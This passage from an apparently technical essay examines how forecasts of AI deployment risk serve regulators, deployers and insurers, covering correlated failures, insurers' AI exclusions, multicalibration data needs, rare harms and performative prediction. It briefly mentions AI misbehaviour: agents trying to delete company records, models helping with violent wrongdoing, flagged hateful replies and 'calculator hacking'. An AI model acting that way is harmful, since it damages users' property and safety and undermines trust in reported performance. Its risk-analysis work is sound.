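|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6% | 78 | 81 |
| 0.5% chance that all fail together, otherwise independent | 6% | 75 | about 540 |
| All fail together or none do | 6% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The insurer needs 1,800 on top of its premiums in the first row, and 94,000 in the last, to pay every claim in 99 years out of 100. Yet the forecasts are 6% in every row, which is the true probability. Any formula that takes only these forecasts as input must give the same capital in all three situations, so no post-processing of the forecasts can give the right amount in each.

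This doesn't contradict the omniprediction theorems, which cover losses averaged case by case, because the 99th percentile of total claims isn't such an average. Expected claims are, although the insurer can calculate them correctly only if the forecasts are right on average.

The table also shows why the choice of tail measure matters. The 99th percentile is called the *value at risk*, and the average over the worst 1% is the *conditional value at risk*. In the second row, the shared failure is too rare to raise the value at risk, which is slightly lower than for independent policies, but the conditional value at risk is almost seven times higher. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) describes the two measures as complementary, because the value at risk is the loss a user can guarantee not to exceed in the better outcomes, and the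 conditional value at risk is the average loss in the rest.

According to *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), the best format for users who care about value at risk in individual cases is a *prediction set*, a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The user then picks the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. For a policy with a 6% risk, a 95% set must include a claim, while a 90% set can leave it out. But 1,000 such sets, one per policy, would again be the same in every row of the table.

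### Many customers, a few models

Insurers worry about the bottom rows of that table because many of their customers rely on the same few AI models. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He said they can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". CSIS compares this to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which showed the same pattern in conventional software.

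The specialist insurers that do cover AI limit their payments to between $25 million and $50 million per customer. These limits cap the size of each claim but not the number of claims. If 1,000 customers each claimed $25 million after the same failure, the total would be $25 billion.

Many general insurers are preparing to exclude AI altogether. In January 2026, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy language for US insurers introduced forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One form removes cover for both bodily injury and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The other removes cover only for advertising injury, so physical harm stays covered. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. In July, Verisk's unit confirmed it was drafting exclusions for AI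 agents too.

These filings don't show how strongly AI losses are correlated. AIG, for instance, told a regulator that generative AI is a broad technology, that claims involving it will probably increase, and that the company has no current plans to use its exclusion. CSIS also attributes the filings to a rapid rise in lawsuits and to insurers' inability to see how their customers use AI. It describes mass claims from a single model defect only as a possibility.

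The real risk probably falls between the first and last rows of the table. Customers use different models, instructions and safeguards, so one defect needn't harm them all. But the second row shows that even a 0.5% chance of a shared failure can dominate the worst years, and none of the published estimates discussed earlier gives insurers the probability of such a failure.

### A limited budget for safeguards

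A regulator can also need information about the whole population, even if it cares only about average losses. In the earlier example of 500 chat assistants with a 2% risk and 500 agents with a 10% risk, a regulator with no budget limit safeguards all 500 agents, for a total expected loss of 700. If its budget covers only 300 safeguards, the best it can do is protect 300 of the agents, which raises its expected loss to 900.

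The ordinary best-response rule fails here because it would have the regulator safeguard every agent with a 10% forecast. The regulator could instead safeguard each one with 60% probability. But if the population had only 300 agents, the right probability would be 100%, even though each agent's forecast would still be 10%, so the best action for one agent depends on the forecasts for the others.

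*Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni Navon and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem can arise under a simple budget limit even when every forecast is the true probability. In the paper's solution, the user plans for the whole population at once. The user treats the forecasts as correct, simulates the population's outcomes from them, and finds the best plan that meets the constraints. This regulator would rank the deployments by forecast and work down the list until the money runs out.

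The resulting plan approximately satisfies the constraints and does nearly as well as the best benchmark rule that satisfies them. The lab can train the predictor without knowing the budget or the user's losses, but it has to know which groups the constraints may refer to, for example if a law requires equal spending on chat assistants and agents. If the losses and constraints are convex and Lipschitz, the forecast must be multicalibrated within each of those groups. For some common losses and a budget limit, calibration and multiaccuracy within each group are enough. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025) extends omniprediction to constraints that apply over a long sequence of cases.

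The 2023 method handles the regulator's budget, because average spending per deployment is an average over cases, but it doesn't handle the insurer's capital. If the insurer simulated its 1,000 policies by drawing each outcome separately, it would find about 78 claims at the 99th percentile, no matter how the real failures were related.

### Forecasting the whole portfolio

The obvious remedy is to treat the insurer's whole portfolio as one case. The context would be the number of policies and the models the insurer's customers use, and the outcome would be the year's total loss. The methods for real-valued outcomes could, in principle, produce one forecast that serves insurers with different rules for setting capital.

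Each portfolio produces only one total per year, so after ten years the insurer has 10,000 policy outcomes but only ten totals. Under Lu and colleagues' bound for a single amount, reducing the error to a tenth of its current size would take 1,000 times as many observations, or 10,000 years of totals.

The insurer also learns little about rare shared failures from ten annual totals. If the chance of such a failure is 0.5% a year, there is a 95% chance of seeing none in a decade. Without one, the insurer's records would look just like those of independent policies with a 5.5% risk.

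Combining the records of fifty insurers gives fifty totals a year. But if their customers all use the same models, a shared failure hits all fifty in the same year, so the totals provide less information than fifty independent ones would. Monthly totals would provide more observations, but mostly of ordinary months.

Insurers have dealt with a similar lack of data on terrorism by inventing scenarios. Under a US law on terrorism insurance, they must estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this regularly for AI. One group would write detailed scenarios, and underwriters working independently would estimate the probability and cost of each.

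Their starting point is a standard insurance model, in which the total loss X is the sum of the losses Z from a random number N of events:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The simplest version assumes that losses from different events are independent. An insurer can still use it for shared failures by counting a model's failure as one event instead of counting each claim separately. In the second row of the table, a shared failure costs 100,000 and has a 0.5% chance each year, so it adds 500 to the expected yearly loss.

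Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under certain assumptions, adding imagined scenarios gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. The scenarios give the insurer a loss for the whole portfolio, which individual forecasts can't. But they don't supply outcomes, so a developer can't use them to train an omnipredictor or check whether the underwriters' probabilities are right.

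A lab could make the problem easier by publishing the shared risk separately. For the second row, it would publish a 0.5% chance of a failure that affects every deployment, and a 5.5% risk for each deployment in a year without such a failure. Each insurer could then combine these numbers with its own records of which customers use which models. The outcomes of individual deployments would soon show whether 5.5% was about right, but the 0.5% would remain largely a matter of judgement.

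## How much data the guarantee needs, and the problem of rare harms

A forecaster who must satisfy every user against every possible rival rule has to learn the true probability p*, and the data this requires explode with the number of features that describe a case. By the classical bound that Gibbs and Tibshirani cite, an average error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 past cases if each case has one numerical feature, and about a trillion if it has ten. (Counts like these leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only their order of magnitude means anything.)

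Limiting the benchmark class removes this problem. The amount of data needed then depends on the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that its yes-or-no rules can divide in every possible way. If the rules act on a deployment when its risk score exceeds a cut-off, and differ only in the cut-off, the VC dimension is 1. Some of these rules act on a given deployment and others don't, but no rule acts on the lower-scoring of two deployments without also acting on the higher-scoring one. If the rules instead apply a cut-off to a weighted sum of nine features, with any choice of weights and cut-off, the VC dimension is 10.

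With n independent past cases, the omniprediction error for all bounded proper losses falls as √(VC/n), the same rate as for training on a single loss. If the VC dimension is 10, reaching an error of 0.01 therefore takes 10/0.01² = 100,000 observed outcomes. Estimating p* from the same nine features with the same precision would take about 10²² outcomes.

A lab could collect 100,000 outcomes from ordinary chat traffic, but an ε of 0.01 is a weak guarantee. The uniform 6% forecast would violate it for the regulator, whose shortfall was 0.015, but meet it for the deployer, whose shortfall was 0.01.

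The method behind this rate first finds the best benchmark rule for each of about √n evenly spaced cut-offs, then combines these rules into one forecast. With 100,000 outcomes, it would use 256 cut-offs. The rules can agree and disagree in far too many ways for a developer to check the incident rate in each. Gibbs and Tibshirani instead merge the rules for neighbouring cut-offs in pairs, using past outcomes to settle each conflict, and repeat until one predictor remains after eight rounds.

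### What full calibration costs

The earlier training methods aim for calibrated multiaccuracy or multicalibration, which both need more data. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that the error of a calibrated and multiaccurate predictor can't shrink faster than n^(−2/5), even if multiaccuracy has to hold for only one very simple rule. Calibration favours a few distinct forecast values, because a developer can check it only if many cases share each value, but multiaccuracy may require the forecast to follow fine differences between cases.

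This lower bound assumes that the predictor gives a fixed forecast for each context. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) determined how much randomness helps. When the number of groups is moderate, a randomised predictor needs about ε^(−5/2) cases to reach an error of ε, and a fixed one needs about ε^(−8/3). Their randomised method rounds a score to one of two neighbouring values while preserving its average. For example, a score of 5.3% becomes 5% with probability 70% and 6% with probability 30%. Group averages therefore stay the same, and with well-chosen spacing between the values, most of the calibration errors that rounding creates cancel.

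Multicalibration needs even more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about ε^(−3) cases are necessary and sufficient. Calibration alone needs only ε^(−2), because a developer can achieve it by forecasting the overall average for everyone. The original 2018 multicalibration algorithm needed about ε^(−7).

The proof uses a population in which risk rises in about 1/ε small steps, and a set of groups that forces the forecast to distinguish the steps. Measuring the risk at one step to within ε takes about ε^(−2) cases, so measuring it at every step takes about ε^(−3).

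The larger data requirement doesn't apply if the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks. Four overlapping groups divide the cases into at most 16 cells, and the developer can forecast each cell's observed rate, but 20 groups can produce about a million cells.

Limits on computation can increase the amount of data needed. The methods that reach the best rate check every rule in the class, which is impossible for large classes. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives a method that only calls a standard training routine to find the best-fitting rule, and it needs about VC/ε³ cases. With a VC dimension of 10 and an ε of 0.01, that is 10 million cases, compared with 1.1 million for a method that checks every rule. When the VC dimension is at least about 1/ε, no method limited to a practical number of such calls can use much less data.

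An insurer that wants to know about the tail of its losses needs even more data. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, study statistics that depend on each other, such as the conditional value at risk, which is defined using a quantile. Forecasting k such statistics with multicalibration takes about ε^(−(k+2)) cases when k is at least 2.

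| Aim | Cases needed | With ε = 0.1 | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction, bounded proper losses, per unit of VC dimension | ε^(−2) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised | ε^(−5/2) | 300 | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed forecasts | ε^(−8/3) | 500 | 200,000 |
| Multicalibration | ε^(−3) | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Multicalibration for two linked statistics | ε^(−4) | 10,000 | 100 million |
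| Estimating p* from ten features | ε^(−12) | 1 trillion | 10²⁴ |

Casacuberta and colleagues point out that the gap between the first row and the next three appears only with the usual measure of calibration error, expected calibration error, which adds up the errors at every separate forecast value. Proper calibration, a weaker condition from Okoroafor and colleagues, takes no more data than omniprediction when combined with multiaccuracy. A lab therefore needs the extra data only if it wants each published number to match the observed rate among cases given exactly that number, which users who best-respond don't need.

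### Fixed forecasts without extra data

Until 2026, most methods that used the least data produced randomised predictors. A lab could record one random draw for each deployment, but two identical deployments might still receive different forecasts. Recording one draw for each context avoids this but can ruin calibration.

*Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common contexts. Incidents never happen in the first and always happen in the second. In the first context, a randomised predictor forecasts 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 with probability 1/3. In the second, it reverses these probabilities. An incident then follows a third of the forecasts of 1/3 and two thirds of the forecasts of 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if the lab fixes one of these two forecasts for each context, the calibration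 error is at least 1/6.

Contexts that occur often cause the difficulty. Thousands of separate draws average out if every context is rare, and the developer can measure a very common context's incident rate directly, but many contexts fall between these extremes. Noarov and Roth compute a confidence interval for each context's rate, narrow for common contexts and wide for rare ones, and keep the random forecasts close to that interval. Fixing the draws then does little damage anywhere.

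Their method matches the best randomised rates for both multicalibration and omniprediction. Gibbs and Tibshirani had already achieved this for proper losses, but the new result also covers other losses. A lab can therefore publish one fixed number per context with almost no extra data. The exception is calibrated multiaccuracy, where the fixed version needs more data than the randomised one.

### Experiments with common outcomes

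Gibbs and Tibshirani compared three methods: boosting towards calibrated multiaccuracy, a two-player game, and their own method of merging rules. Their first test used simulated cases with one feature, x, and linear benchmark rules.

| x | Share of cases | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.45 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.85 | 30% | 40% |

A user with a 75% cut-off wants to act only on the middle group. A linear rule can't isolate that group, so the best one also acts on the first group, which causes a smaller loss than including the larger third group. The best linear rule for a 35% cut-off does not act on the first group. A single forecast has to resolve this conflict, because one rule treats the first group's risk as above 75% and the other treats it as below 35%. The group's true risk is 30%.

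Boosting had the largest omniprediction error at every sample size. The game did best with little data, and the merging method caught up as the data grew.

The second test used Walmart sales forecasts from 43 entrants in a competition. The task was to predict whether a shop would sell at least one unit of a product on a given day. Gibbs and Tibshirani chose the best entrant for each cut-off using data from day 7, combined the chosen forecasts using day 14, and tested the result on day 21. Boosting again did worst, and did worse even than the best single entrant, which has no omniprediction guarantee. With 16 cut-offs, the game had almost no error after 25 training cases, probably because its starting mixture of the entrants' forecasts was already good.

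These results support the theory's ranking of the methods, with some reservations. The main comparisons show each method at a setting that performed well, but a developer wouldn't know that setting in advance. The theory also requires fresh data at many steps, while the experiments reused the same data throughout. Finally, both tests involve common events, an outcome that happens in 69% of the simulated cases and the sale of a unit, so they provide little evidence about rare harms.

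Hansen, Devic and colleagues, in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether it is worth correcting a trained model's calibration within many groups. Their models ranged from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters, and their data included tables, images and text. Models that were already calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too, and the correction mainly helped models that were poorly calibrated to begin with. A lab could therefore start with ordinary calibration, then check the groups before deciding whether to correct for them. The check is still necessary because a forecast like the uniform 6% is calibrated overall but not within groups.

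### When always forecasting zero passes

Suppose a harm has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and costs 100,000 times as much as the safeguard that prevents it. If the safeguard costs 1, going without it costs 10 on average, so the user should use the safeguard in every case.

If a forecaster always predicts zero, this user never acts and loses ten times as much as they would by always acting. But when losses are divided by the largest possible loss, 100,000, the loss is only 0.0001 from never acting and 0.00001 from always acting. The difference is 0.00009, so the zero forecast satisfies any guarantee with an ε of 0.0001 or more.

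To rule it out, the developer needs an ε below 0.00009. At the general rate, that takes on the order of 100 million cases per unit of VC dimension, or a billion for weighted sums of nine features. If both the harm and the user's cut-off were ten times smaller, it would take 100 times as many cases.

If OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations were independent cases, they would support an ε of about 0.003 for a VC dimension of 10. GPT-5.4's rate of helping with violent wrongdoing was only 0.00016, far below that ε, so a forecast of zero would pass however much the behaviour would harm the user.

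Rare groups raise a similar problem. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends omniprediction so that one predictor serves every user within every group in a chosen set. The permitted error in a group is ε divided by the square root of the group's share of cases. For a group containing 1% of cases it is 10ε, much better than the factor of 200 in the bound from the 2021 proof. For a group containing one case in 10,000 it is 100ε, so an error of 0.01 within the group again requires an ε of 0.0001 and about 100 million cases. Only 10,000 of these belong to the group, the same number the developer would need if it studied the group alone, so the method can't make up for a lack of cases in a group.

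### Bounds that depend on the size of the loss

The simplest rare-harm problems can need far fewer than 100 million cases. Suppose every case has the same risk and the developer only wants to know whether that risk exceeds this user's cut-off of 1 in 100,000. Among 100,000 cases, we expect one harm if the risk is at the cut-off and ten if it is 1 in 10,000, so seeing ten would be strong evidence that the user should act.

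The general bound is so much larger because it has to hold for outcomes that are close to a coin toss, whose averages fluctuate most. Over 10,000 cases, the observed rate typically differs from the true rate by 0.005 for an outcome with a probability of 50%, but by only 0.0001 for one with a probability of 1 in 10,000. For a single loss, standard learning theory has bounds that account for this and are smaller when the best rule's loss is small. In the example, they would require about 10,000 cases per unit of VC dimension.

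The omniprediction guarantees described so far don't shrink in this way. *Fast Rates for Swap-Agnostic Learning of Proper Losses* (Okoroafor, 2026) has the closest result, a bound that depends on the smoothness of the loss. For convex proper losses that change no faster than the forecast, the error falls as n^(−2/3), even against a rival who can switch rules depending on the forecast. An ε of 0.0001 would take about a million cases at that rate. For all bounded proper losses the rate stays at n^(−1/2), and Okoroafor shows that this can't be improved. The user with the rare harm has a hard cut-off, so the faster rate doesn't apply.

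Phasing in the safeguard wouldn't help this user either. Suppose the safeguard rises steadily from zero strength at a forecast of 0 to full strength at a forecast of 1 in 10,000. If a harm occurs, the scaled loss falls from about 1 to almost 0 over that range, about 10,000 times as fast as the forecast rises. The fast bound grows in proportion to this steepness, so it would require about a trillion cases.

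Log loss is more promising because it gives very low cut-offs a lot of weight. Liu and colleagues' bound on its total regret doesn't grow with the number of cases, and grows only logarithmically with the number of benchmarks. Suppose there are ten benchmarks, and one always forecasts the true risk, 1 in 10,000. A forecaster who never goes above the user's cut-off has an average log loss at least 0.00014 higher than this benchmark. Ignoring constants, that forecaster would violate the guarantee after about 16,000 cases.

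This calculation gives labs a reason to train and test forecasts of rare harms with log loss. The Brier score would be a poor choice, since always forecasting zero scores only 0.00000001 worse than forecasting the true risk. But when risks differ between cases, a low log loss, like a low Brier score, doesn't guarantee good decisions at every cut-off. The data would also be thin, since 16,000 cases would contain only one or two harms on average. A better bound doesn't help with a catastrophe that has never happened.

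### What replaces the missing outcomes

Developers can fill the gap with expert judgement or simulation, but the guarantee then covers something else. A predictor trained on simulated outcomes is an omnipredictor for the simulated world. To carry the guarantee over to the real one, let D be the average distance between the simulated probabilities and p*. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, replacing simulated outcomes with real ones changes the expected loss of any rule by at most D. It can raise the loss of the user who follows the forecast and lower that of the benchmark rule, so the real shortfall is at most

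ε + 2D

More simulated cases reduce ε but leave D unchanged. If experts put the rare harm at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, a developer could simulate 100 million cases from that estimate and train a predictor that matches it almost perfectly. The forecasts would settle around 1 in a million, below the user's cut-off, so the user would never act. To bring 2D below the 0.00009 that matters here, the experts would already need to know the risk to within about 0.000045.

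With expert-elicited models like those for cyberattacks, a lab can therefore promise that users will decide well if the experts' estimates are right. A lab that replays conversations can make a promise about what an automated grader flags. Either promise may be useful, as long as the lab says which one it is making.

A lab can also keep the guarantee about real outcomes by adding the experts' forecasts to the benchmark class. The predictor then has to do nearly as well as the experts for every user. But the lab still needs real outcomes to find out when the experts are right, and the additive error is as large as before.

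Near misses may be the most useful substitute. Suppose 1% of cases involve a dangerous action, such as an agent trying to delete a company's records, and one in 100 of these actions causes the harm. The user can treat each dangerous action as costing 1,000, a hundredth of the harm's cost. Never acting still costs 10 on average, but the largest loss is now 1,000 instead of 100,000, so the scaled shortfall rises from 0.00009 to 0.009. Ruling out the zero forecast now takes about 12,000 cases per unit of VC dimension, 10,000 times fewer than before.

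The guarantee now covers dangerous actions, so the user has to estimate how often those actions cause harm. If one dangerous action in 50 causes harm among agents and none does among chat assistants, a user who applies the average rate to both will add useless safeguards to chat assistants. A new model's dangerous actions might also cause harm more often. The 12,000 cases would contain about 120 dangerous actions and perhaps one harm, which is far too few to estimate the rate.

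*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tests a related substitution, using weaker labels in place of true outcomes in data on income, credit, photographs and online comments. Predictors trained on the weaker labels were less well calibrated, and corrections based on weak labels were especially useful for them. Those data sets also contained the true labels, which made it possible to measure how well the weaker ones worked. A lab forecasting a harm that almost never happens has few true labels for that comparison.

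## When forecasts change outcomes and models change

More data doesn't help if the risk changes after the lab has measured it. The risk can change because people act on the forecast, or because new models and uses replace old ones. The basic omniprediction theorem assumes that the forecast doesn't affect outcomes and that future cases resemble past ones.

### A correct forecast that looks wrong

Suppose the lab publishes the true probabilities for the 1,000 deployments, 2% for chat assistants and 10% for agents. The regulator safeguards all 500 agents, and none of them has an incident. The forecast implied 50 incidents among the agents, so it will look too high to anyone who checks it against the outcomes. If the lab retrains on these outcomes, it will forecast 0% for agents, the regulator will drop the safeguards, and the 50 incidents will occur.

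A forecast that changes the chance of the outcome in this way is *performative*. The 10% forecast was correct for agents without safeguards, but once every agent has them, nobody can observe that risk.

Medicine has the same problem. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) consider doctors who used to treat all patients alike and now treat according to a model's forecast. They prove that if the model is calibrated both before and after this switch, the switch did not affect any patient's outcome, because treatment either stayed the same or changed only where treatment had no effect.

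Good accuracy after release can hide harm. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to reserve radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment, although these tumours respond best to it. They die sooner, as predicted, so the model still ranks patients accurately by survival.

A lab might instead look for a forecast that remains right after people react to it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this idea to a debate among economists. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts can influence outcomes and still be calibrated. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can find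 such forecasts efficiently, however people react, if it can choose them partly at random.

No fixed forecast for agents has this property. If the forecast is 5% or lower, the regulator does nothing and 10% of agents have incidents, while above 5% it acts and none do. But the lab could give about half the agents a forecast of 5% and the rest 5.1%. About 5.05% of agents would then have incidents, which matches the average forecast. The regulator's total cost would be about 950, compared with 700 when the lab publishes a forecast of 10%, which looks wrong because the regulator acts and no incidents occur.

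Perdomo also proves that a forecast calibrated in this sense can be the least accurate one available. Suppose an event happens with exactly the probability the forecaster announces. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, the worst possible in this case. A forecast of zero would have prevented the event and received a perfect score.

### Forecasting the result of each action

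In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2023) avoid the problem by forecasting the outcome under each possible action. Their predictor p(x, a) gives the probability of an incident in context x if the user takes action a. For agents, the lab would publish a 10% risk without safeguards and 0% with them, and the 0% would still look right after the regulator acted.

Let f(x) be the action with the lowest expected loss if these forecasts are correct. The predictor is a *performative omnipredictor* with error ε if, for every loss ℓ in the chosen class,

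E[ℓ(x, f(x), y_f)] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(x, c(x), y_c)] + ε

Here y_f is the outcome that follows from the action f(x), and y_c is the outcome that follows from the benchmark rule's action. Ordinary omniprediction uses the same outcome y on both sides.

Users can want opposite outcomes. A company wants to avoid incidents, for example, while a tester it hires may want to provoke them in a controlled setting. An example from Kim and Perdomo has two equally common types of case and two actions. With one choice of numbers, the outcome has a 90% probability if the action matches the type and a 10% probability if it doesn't. A forecast for each combination serves both users, because the tester can choose the action that matches the type and the company can choose the other. A logistic regression that only adds the effects of type and action would forecast 50% for every combination, because neither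 is correlated with the outcome on its own.

Kim and Perdomo prove that a performative omnipredictor exists for any set of bounded losses, including opposed ones. Its complexity depends on the losses, the benchmark rules and the number of actions, but not on how complicated the true probabilities are. The proof uses the same three steps as the earlier proof with simulated outcomes, but each simulated outcome now depends on the action taken.

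Training is again a form of boosting. The algorithm starts with a forecast of 50% for every action. It then repeatedly searches for a user and a rule whose real and simulated losses differ by at least a set tolerance, and corrects the forecasts each time it finds such a pair. With two actions, losses between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, it makes at most 200 corrections. The final omniprediction error is at most twice the tolerance.

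### Who could assign safeguards at random?

The learning result requires cases where someone assigned the action at random. Ordinary records can mislead because companies may add safeguards where they already expect trouble. Safeguarded deployments could then have more incidents than the rest even if the safeguards work. *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls this difficulty of separating cause from selection an important practical obstacle.

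If the regulator safeguards every agent, the records are no help because they contain no agents without safeguards. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a fundamental trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, and this is an extreme case.

If safeguards are assigned at random, one set of cases is enough to evaluate every benchmark rule. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the 1,000 deployments get safeguards, and the regulator wants to evaluate the rule "safeguard agents only". The coin toss matches the rule for about 250 agents that get safeguards and 250 chat assistants that don't. These 500 deployments cost the regulator 250 for safeguards and 100 for the five expected incidents. Doubling the total of 350 gives 700, the cost of applying the rule to all 1,000 deployments.

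Kim and Perdomo's bound implies that about a million randomised cases are enough to estimate the losses of 1,000 rules for each of ten users to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. Testing the rules one at a time would take data in proportion to the number of rules. Training the whole predictor takes more data than estimating these losses. Their simplest analysis requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ cases, where ε is the allowed error, though they expect later work can improve on this.

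The coin toss raises the regulator's cost during the trial from 700 to 1,100, because it leaves half the agents without safeguards and gives safeguards to chat assistants that don't need them. If 90% of agents and 10% of chat assistants get safeguards instead, the cost is 780. Kim and Perdomo note that their method still works if the odds are known and every action has some chance of being chosen. But with 90/10 odds, the rare assignments count ten times instead of twice, which raises the bound on the data needed by a factor of 25.

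No single organisation could run such a trial across all AI deployments. A lab could randomise safeguards that run on its own servers, such as a second model that checks an agent's commands. A regulator could introduce a new requirement for companies in random order. This would resemble the trials that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend in medicine, which give a forecast to randomly chosen care-givers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other care-givers' patients. When the potential harm is catastrophic, it would be hard to defend withholding a safeguard that probably works.

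Rare harms would also require very large trials, even just to find out whether an action matters. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign predictions at random, compare the outcomes, and give a formula for the minimum size of each group. Applied to safeguards, it gives:

| Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Minimum cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 37 |
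| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 38,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 230,000 |

At these sizes the expected difference is barely statistically significant, so a reliable trial would have to be larger. The test also compares overall rates, so it would miss the effects in Kim and Perdomo's two-type example, where each action raises the risk for one type and lowers it for the other.

### Companies that change category

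In Kim and Perdomo's framework, an action can change the outcome of a case but not which cases arise. The framework therefore excludes strategic behaviour, such as companies changing how they describe a deployment to get a more favourable forecast.

Suppose companies register 200 of the 500 agents as chat assistants to avoid the safeguards. The regulator saves 200 on safeguards but faces 20 more incidents, which cost it 400, so its total cost rises from 700 to 900. Updating the forecast wouldn't fix this, because the 700 deployments now registered as chat assistants have an average risk of 4.3%, still below the regulator's 5% threshold.

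The framework also assumes that an action in one case doesn't affect the others. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives car navigation as a counterexample, because a driver's travel time depends on the routes recommended to other drivers. Attackers who move from safeguarded agents to unprotected chat assistants would also violate the assumption.

### Users who change each other's risks

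Even with honest labels, the regulator, the deployer and the insurer can't each respond to the 10% forecast separately. The table shows what happens to the 500 agents under each combination of decisions.

| Regulator | Deployer | Regulator's cost | Deployer's cost | Insurer's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Pauses | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Safeguards | Keeps running | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| No safeguards | Pauses | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
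| No safeguards | Keeps running | 1,000 | 1,250 | 5,000 |

The forecast is above both thresholds, so the regulator and the deployer both act. Together they spend 1,500 to prevent incidents that the regulator could have prevented for 500. The insurer charges 10 per agent, collects 5,000 and pays no claims.

The outcome can be worse when each party expects the other to act. If the regulator assumes the deployer will pause and the deployer assumes the regulator will require safeguards, neither acts and all 50 incidents happen. An insurer that also expected safeguards and charged nothing for agents would lose 5,000.

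A lab could publish a forecast for every combination of users' actions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten users with two options each have 1,024. Kim and Perdomo's bound on the data needed to evaluate rules grows with the square of the number of actions, so treating each combination as an action would make the bound about 260,000 times larger than it is for two actions. The deployer would still have to guess what the regulator would do.

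The lab's task is much easier if the users decide in order. Once the regulator has announced its safeguards, they become part of the context. The deployer can then look up the risk for a safeguarded agent, see that it is 0%, and keep the agent running. After that, the insurer can set its premium. The lab needs to forecast only the situations that arise at each step, but it has to know the order in which its users will act.

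### When the mix of deployments changes

Now suppose nobody reacts to the forecast, but agents become more popular, so the next 1,000 deployments contain 200 chat assistants and 800 agents. If the risk within each group stays the same, we should expect 84 incidents. Forecasts of 2% for chat assistants and 10% for agents give this total, while the uniform 6% forecast still gives 60.

The new population is a *reweighting* of the old one. Each chat assistant counts 0.4 times as much as before and each agent 1.6 times. Writing these weights as w(x), the average error in the new population is

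E[w(x)(y − p(x))]

with the average taken over the old population. This is a multiaccuracy error, with the weights in place of a group. A developer who checks a whole class of possible weights in advance therefore gets a forecast whose average is nearly right for every population those weights can produce. This property is called *universal adaptability*.

Kim and Perdomo extend it from averages to decisions by multiplying each user's loss by a weight, w(x), during training. The weight is the same for every action in a given context, so it doesn't change which action is best, and users don't need to know how the population has changed. But handling large changes takes much more data. If some deployments might become ten times as common, the bound on the data needed grows by a factor of 100.

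The usual alternative is to estimate the weights from a sample of the new population, but *HappyMap* (2023) points out that this is impossible if no sample exists at training time. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) reports that multicalibrated predictors do as well as this alternative and often better. *Multi-CATE* (2024) applies the idea to estimates of how much a treatment changes the outcome, which a user needs to know when choosing safeguards.

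Panprediction, developed by Balakrishnan and colleagues, extends omniprediction to groups. It serves users who each care about only part of the population, such as an insurer whose customers all run agents. The developer fixes the possible losses, groups and benchmark rules in advance, and each user then picks a loss and a group. For the guarantee to hold, the forecast must be right on average within each group, among cases where the forecast is below one cut-off and a benchmark rule's value is below another, whatever cut-offs are chosen.

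Their method needs about 1/ε² cases for a randomised predictor and 1/ε³ for a fixed one, multiplied by a measure of how complex the groups and rules are. Allowing more losses barely increases that number. All the cases come from one population, so the guarantee covers new combinations of users and groups within that population but not new kinds of deployment.

### Why a new model is different

Reweighting can make old cases more or less common, but it can't create cases that never occurred. If the context includes which model is running, a new model has no past cases to reweight. If the context leaves the model out, old and new cases may look identical, but the risk in a given context changes with the model, which violates universal adaptability's assumption that this risk stays the same.

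In OpenAI's data, the rate of flagged hateful content went up, down and up again over four models.

| Model | Flagged hateful replies per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 |

A forecaster who assumed no change would have been off by at least a factor of two each time. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so earlier records contained no examples of it.

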